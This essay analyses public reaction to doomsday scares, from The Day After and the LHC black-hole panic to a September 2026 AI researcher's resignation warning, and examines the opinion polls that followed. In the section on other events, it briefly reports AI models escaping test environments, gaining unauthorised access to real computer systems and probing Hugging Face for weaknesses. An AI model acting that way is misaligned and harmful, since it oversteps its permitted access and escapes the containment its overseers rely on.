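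*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for an earlier collider on Long Island, had already made a similar argument based on the Moon, which has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray strikes. CERN hoped its own report would dispel public fears, according to Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (June 2008). The report did not prevent a scare in September. Time's *Collider Triggers End-of-World Fears* described the latest fear as a black hole "next week". Frank Wilczek, a physicist who had publicly defended such experiments, received death threats, according to TechRadar's *Scientists get death threats from idiots over possible apocalypse*, and large numbers of frightened people contacted CERN's press office.

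Opponents also went to court. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed one lawsuit for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN has legal immunity in its host countries. Johnson (2009) points out in *The Black Hole Case* that no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. He also thought a judge would struggle to find a disinterested expert, since physicists had careers to protect and everyone had a stake in the planet's survival. Four of the review's five authors worked at CERN, though other physicists could check their calculations.

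UMR Research ran a rare poll on the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008. Of the 750 New Zealanders surveyed, 53% had followed the story moderately or very closely. Curia's *Hadron Collider* (2008) reports that 27% were at least moderately concerned that the collider would end the world, but the New Zealand Herald gives this as 27% of those who had followed the story, which would be about 14% of all respondents. Science Media Centre's *Kiwis surveyed on the Large Hadron Collider* agrees with the Herald but adds that 10% of all respondents were concerned about a black hole. The true figure is probably nearer to a tenth than a quarter, which is still a lot of people, given that almost every physicist had dismissed the danger.

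The Large Hadron Collider started on 10 September 2008, and no disaster followed. That month the beams only circulated around the ring, and nine days after the start a fault shut the machine down for more than a year. The high-energy collisions, the only part that anyone had a reason to fear, didn't begin until March 2010. The scare had peaked on the start date reported in the newspapers, about a year and a half before the supposed danger. After that, the idea of a collider disaster continued partly as entertainment, and *ALICE and the Apocalypse* describes how films and novels have used it.

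### What the famous cases share

| Case | Vivid images | Expert support for the danger | Fixed date | Measured or reported effect | Evidence that it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Yes | Strong | Broadcast | Changed feelings about nuclear war, same support for a freeze | Anecdotes after six months |
| *The Day After Tomorrow* | Yes | Strong for climate change, weak for the plot | Release | Slightly more concern | Web traffic stayed high for 19 days |
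| Grey goo | Yes, in name and fiction | One engineer, who later retreated | None | Headlines and a novel | Revived 14 years after the book |
| Large Hadron Collider | A black hole, which nobody could see | Almost none | Start of the machine | About a tenth or more of New Zealanders concerned | Mostly in fiction |

A scare can spread without expert backing. Nearly all physicists agreed that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, but their reassurances gave the story more airtime and spread the rumour to people who had missed it. Johnston reported in *LHC fever hits the UK* (2008) that, days before the collider started up, a former head of CERN went on BBC radio to tell listeners that a black hole would not destroy the world.

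A fixed date seems to be a better predictor of when people pay attention than of whether they do. Interest in the two films and the collider was concentrated around a day that everyone knew in advance. Grey goo had no such day, and 17 years passed between Drexler's book and the headlines about Prince Charles.

Humans cause the disaster in all four cases, so the cases can't show whether a human cause attracts more attention. Natural disasters can also draw large audiences. *Armageddon* (1998), about an asteroid, earned roughly $550 million worldwide, about as much as *The Day After Tomorrow* did six years later. The cases also can't show whether vivid images attract more attention, since nearly every famous scenario has them. The availability heuristic suggests that such images would help people recall the danger, but obscure scenarios may be just as vivid.

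These cases are in the record because they became famous. Suppose that 40 films and experiments combined vivid images with a human-made disaster and a fixed date, but only four attracted much notice. Someone who studied only those four might conclude that these features guarantee attention, even though the other 36 had them too. A better comparison would include films such as *Testament*, in which the people of a small Californian town die slowly of radiation sickness. It reached American cinemas within weeks of *The Day After*, when nuclear war was already in the news, but it did not have 100 million people watching on the same night.

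## The warnings by AI researchers in September 2026 and the polls around them

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Over the next month, pollsters repeatedly asked people how dangerous they thought AI was. The pollsters had no advance notice of the warning, unlike Schofield and Pavelchak, who could survey people before *The Day After* because they knew when ABC would broadcast it.

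The episode is a natural experiment, meaning that it changed what people heard but was not arranged by researchers studying its effects. The effects of such an event are clear if it is sudden, pollsters ask the same question shortly before and after, and little else changes in between. The warnings were sudden enough, but few pollsters had asked the right question beforehand, and much else was happening.

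### What the researchers wrote

Coxon, 27, announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

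In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the researcher argued the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to move fast, though he didn't claim it was fake. In his view, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

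Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

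News outlets disagree slightly about the dates. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* dates Hubinger's reply to Tuesday, while Stanciuc dates it to Wednesday. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* says Coxon spoke on Wednesday. Time zones probably explain this, since a post written on Tuesday evening in California appears on Wednesday morning in Europe.

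Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that Hubinger's estimate was his own, not Anthropic's. He considered the risk from current models low and was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had already estimated the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Axios explained that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders were more likely to take it literally, as they would if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of disaster.

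Some of the warnings covered more than extinction. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Unless alignment improved, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that Wednesday, expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, in which case "most people could die". If the survivors lived badly under machines they couldn't control, that would be a degraded future. But headline writers favoured "kill all humans", and pollsters mostly asked about humanity's destruction or survival, so the episode adds little evidence on how much public attention degraded futures attract.

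### How the warning spread

Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, though that figure probably counts views rather than people. By 9 September, when Axios interviewed Coxon for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), the count had passed 115 million.

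Researchers had resigned from AI companies, mostly OpenAI, with similar warnings before. Fortune (2026) noted that this time two serving employees publicly backed some of what Coxon had said. Axios thought the warning became far more explosive once Hubinger replied. The dispute over whether such warnings are marketing continued, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity vested, which removes one financial motive for him but not for the company.

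The warning also reached people who don't usually follow AI. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), a technology reporter described a group chat with journalists who cover other subjects, in which an arts reporter asked for thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse". The technology reporter wanted more evidence from Coxon. Like Lichtenberg, the reporter suggested that dislike of data centres had made people more willing to listen, and also pointed to their fears about jobs.

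### What pollsters asked in the following month

On 10 September, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether they thought AI could realistically wipe out humanity. Eight days later, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which it presented as a response to that week's warnings. "Impact" can include job losses as well as deaths, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Britons are more worried about extinction.

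Pollsters surveyed Americans more often. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll that the London firm Public First conducted for *Politico*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed before the end of September. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

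| Date in 2026 | Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 September | Public First, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% said at least moderate |
| Published 18 September | CBS News | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| 18–21 September | YouGov, for *The Economist* | Seriousness of AI's risks | 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said very serious |
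| Published 30 September | Quinnipiac | Future AI systems threatening human survival | 73% were concerned |
| Published 8 October | AP-NORC | Pace of AI development | 64% said too fast |

The 63% in the first row combines three answers. In Public First's poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described all three answers as fear, though a person can consider a risk moderate without being afraid of it.

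This result is hard to compare with the 27% of voters who told The Argument in May and June that extinction by AI was likely, because the change depends on which of the three groups in Public First's poll count as thinking it likely. If all three count, the share more than doubled over the summer. If only the "almost certain" and "significant" groups count (37%), it rose by ten points, and if only the "almost certain" group counts, it fell by ten. The two polls also covered different populations, since The Argument interviewed registered voters.

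Quinnipiac's 73% consists of 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. The question was mild, asking only whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 British adults, taken in December, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. Britons may worry more than Americans, but a mild question had already drawn a figure this high before any of September's warnings, so the 73% isn't evidence that the warnings alarmed anybody.

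### Questions repeated in the same words

Quinnipiac also asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. This question provides the best comparison because Quinnipiac had asked it before. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53%.

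| Quinnipiac poll | Expected more harm than good |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% |
| March 2026 | 55% |
| September 2026 | 53% |

All of the rise came before the warnings. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance could shift the difference between two polls by about four points either way. The true change between March and September was therefore probably between a fall of six points and a rise of two.

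A comparison like this also assumes that opinion would have stood still if nothing had happened. Over the previous year it hadn't:

11 points ÷ 11 months = 1 point per month

At that rate, 61% would have expected more harm than good by the end of September, eight points more than Quinnipiac found. The earlier rise had probably already levelled off, though two readings before the warnings are too few to tell. The gap is no reason to think that Coxon's post calmed people down.

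The question also isn't about extinction. Someone could come to believe that AI could kill everyone in 2035 and still expect it to be useful at work until then. So Quinnipiac's figures make it unlikely that the warnings turned many Americans against AI in daily life, but concern about extinction may have grown without showing up in the answers.

YouGov has a more relevant series, having asked Americans about AI ending humanity since 2023. Among all adults, concern fell between 2023 and March 2025, then recovered by six points by June 2025, more than a year before Coxon resigned. The comparison of liberals and conservatives in 2023 and 2026 shows a large change in one group, but figures from only two dates can't show whether concern rose gradually over three years or jumped in a single week.

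Other surveys found that Americans had been growing warier of AI for months. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes had cooled after improving for two years, most sharply among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) charts responses that include interviews from late June. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reported that people were using AI more but their opinion of it had worsened, and that seven in ten expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

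Polls on the pace of AI development don't show a jump either. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's October poll, a month after the warnings. The pollsters and wording differ, so this isn't evidence of a fall. But anyone who saw only the October figure might easily have attributed it to the warnings.

### Other events that could have changed opinion

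The summer's news had already made runaway AI easier to imagine. Huamani reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that models had escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. The pauses may have reassured people, or may have convinced them that the danger was real because competing companies were willing to stop for it.

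More such news came out between the polls. On 16 September, the day after Public First finished interviewing, The Express Tribune published a report that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main hack. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" and didn't mention the resignation. Respondents who had never heard of Coxon could have been thinking of the hacks.

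Earlier that month, days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had warned that AI was entering a dangerous phase. Axios observed that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

Concern should have risen in the summer and stayed high if the hacks did most to raise it, whereas an effect of Coxon's post should appear within days of 8 September. Weekly polls with the same question from June to October could have distinguished these causes. Asking respondents whether they had heard of the resignation would help less, because people who follow AI news closely were probably already more worried.

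### Liberals and conservatives

Party politics is another possible cause, and the polls show a clearer change in it. In an earlier study by the research group Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In 2023 conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to tell YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 liberals were more likely to say so, by 17 points.

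The table puts this next to other questions from 2026. "Left" means liberals, Democrats or people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and "right" means conservatives, Republicans or people who voted for Donald Trump.

| Poll | Answer | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 44% | +17 |
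| YouGov, February–March 2026 | Concerned about "a technology" ending the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
| Public First, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Public First, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks | 58% | 44% | +14 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |

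Only the first two rows use the same question. The other gaps vary partly because the pollsters used different cutoffs. Public First's 60% of Trump voters includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, whereas YouGov's 29% of Republicans excludes those who thought the risks somewhat serious. The 24-point gap in late September is therefore weak evidence that the warnings increased the partisan divide. A nine-point gap on "a technology" had opened by March, though that question covers more than AI.

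Voters may have been following their politicians. According to the Express Tribune, President Trump had played down fears about AI and treated its development as an economic priority. Democrats were calling for caution. Senator Chris Van Hollen said "we need to pump the brakes" until the country had rules, and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on its dangers.

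People may also worry more about a powerful technology when the other party is in charge of regulating it. A Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, so liberals had a reason to become more worried. By the same logic, conservatives should have become less worried, but their concern hardly changed. Perhaps the hacks and warnings raised it by about as much as Trump's election lowered it, but YouGov's two figures aren't enough to confirm that.

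Liberals may have been more receptive to the warnings. In focus groups held before Coxon's post and described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), statements by the heads of AI companies persuaded liberals more than conservatives. But the parties differ mostly in degree. Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In Public First's poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause development, while 31% of all adults wanted it to continue.

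### People who misuse AI and AI that acts on its own

Most of the polls can't separate fear of runaway technology from fear of what people might do with AI. Quinnipiac asked about this directly. When respondents had to say which concerned them more, 52% chose AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. Among those who picked one of the two dangers, about six in ten picked misuse:

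52 ÷ (52 + 33) ≈ 0.61

This result counts against the idea that runaway technology stands out. The poll came out three weeks after a warning about uncontrollable machines was widely reported, at the end of a summer in which AI models had escaped their testing environments. If people generally worry more about a machine that acts on its own than about a person with a dangerous tool, conditions were very favourable for the poll to show it.

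The comparison measures only which concern is greater, and a respondent could be extremely worried about both. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse. The figures don't quite support that, since they measure how many people were more worried about misuse, and some of them may have been only slightly more worried.

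Misuse is also the broader category. People already use AI for fraud and fake videos, so examples come to mind easily, and "harm to humanity" can include harm of any severity. The answers might shift if Quinnipiac asked which was more likely to kill everyone. A respondent who fears a terrorist with an engineered virus would still choose misuse, but one who was thinking of scams might not.

The preference also fits the Dutch research on seals, in which people objected more to harm when a small group caused it for profit. Misuse always involves someone who is at fault. The makers of an autonomous AI system didn't intend the harm, although respondents could still blame them for building it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Public First's poll, about half of respondents believed that the leaders who warn of human extinction mean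 it, while 26% called the warnings marketing. These views are compatible, because someone can believe that a company's leader is sincerely frightened and still not trust that person to act well.

On the other hand, a third of Americans is a large share for a danger that has so far consisted mostly of test failures and predictions. We can't tell whether September's warnings increased that share, because Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for this question. Both options involve AI, so the result doesn't show how autonomous AI compares with nuclear war or climate change, which usually ranked above AI in earlier lists of what might end humanity.

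### Priority in the autumn

The warnings changed what people could read about AI and may have changed how much it worried them. It is harder to establish whether AI became a more important issue to voters. Before the warnings, only 6% of voters polled by The Argument put it among their top two issues. Gallup's figure was even lower and didn't rise between August and September, though some of the September interviews may have taken place before Coxon's post.

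Support for regulation was high. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down. CBS News also found more support for slowing development than for stopping it.

Some of these questions did mention a trade-off. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In Public First's poll, 48% thought AI was already good enough and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Agreeing to give up some future benefits is a slightly stronger commitment than agreeing that safety matters, but respondents didn't have to choose between AI and the cost of living as priorities.

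No published poll from October, the November midterms or the weeks after them seems to repeat The Argument's question. AP-NORC's October figure concerns the pace of development, so it can't substitute for such a poll. Election results can't either, because a voter worried about extinction may have faced two candidates with the same position on AI, or chosen between them based on taxes.

Pollsters could fairly easily repeat the question. With another sample of about 3,000 registered voters, even a rise from 6% to 8% would be larger than chance usually produces. They could also ask voters who list AI what about it made them do so, since a voter who has lost a job to AI and one who expects it to kill everybody would otherwise give the same answer.
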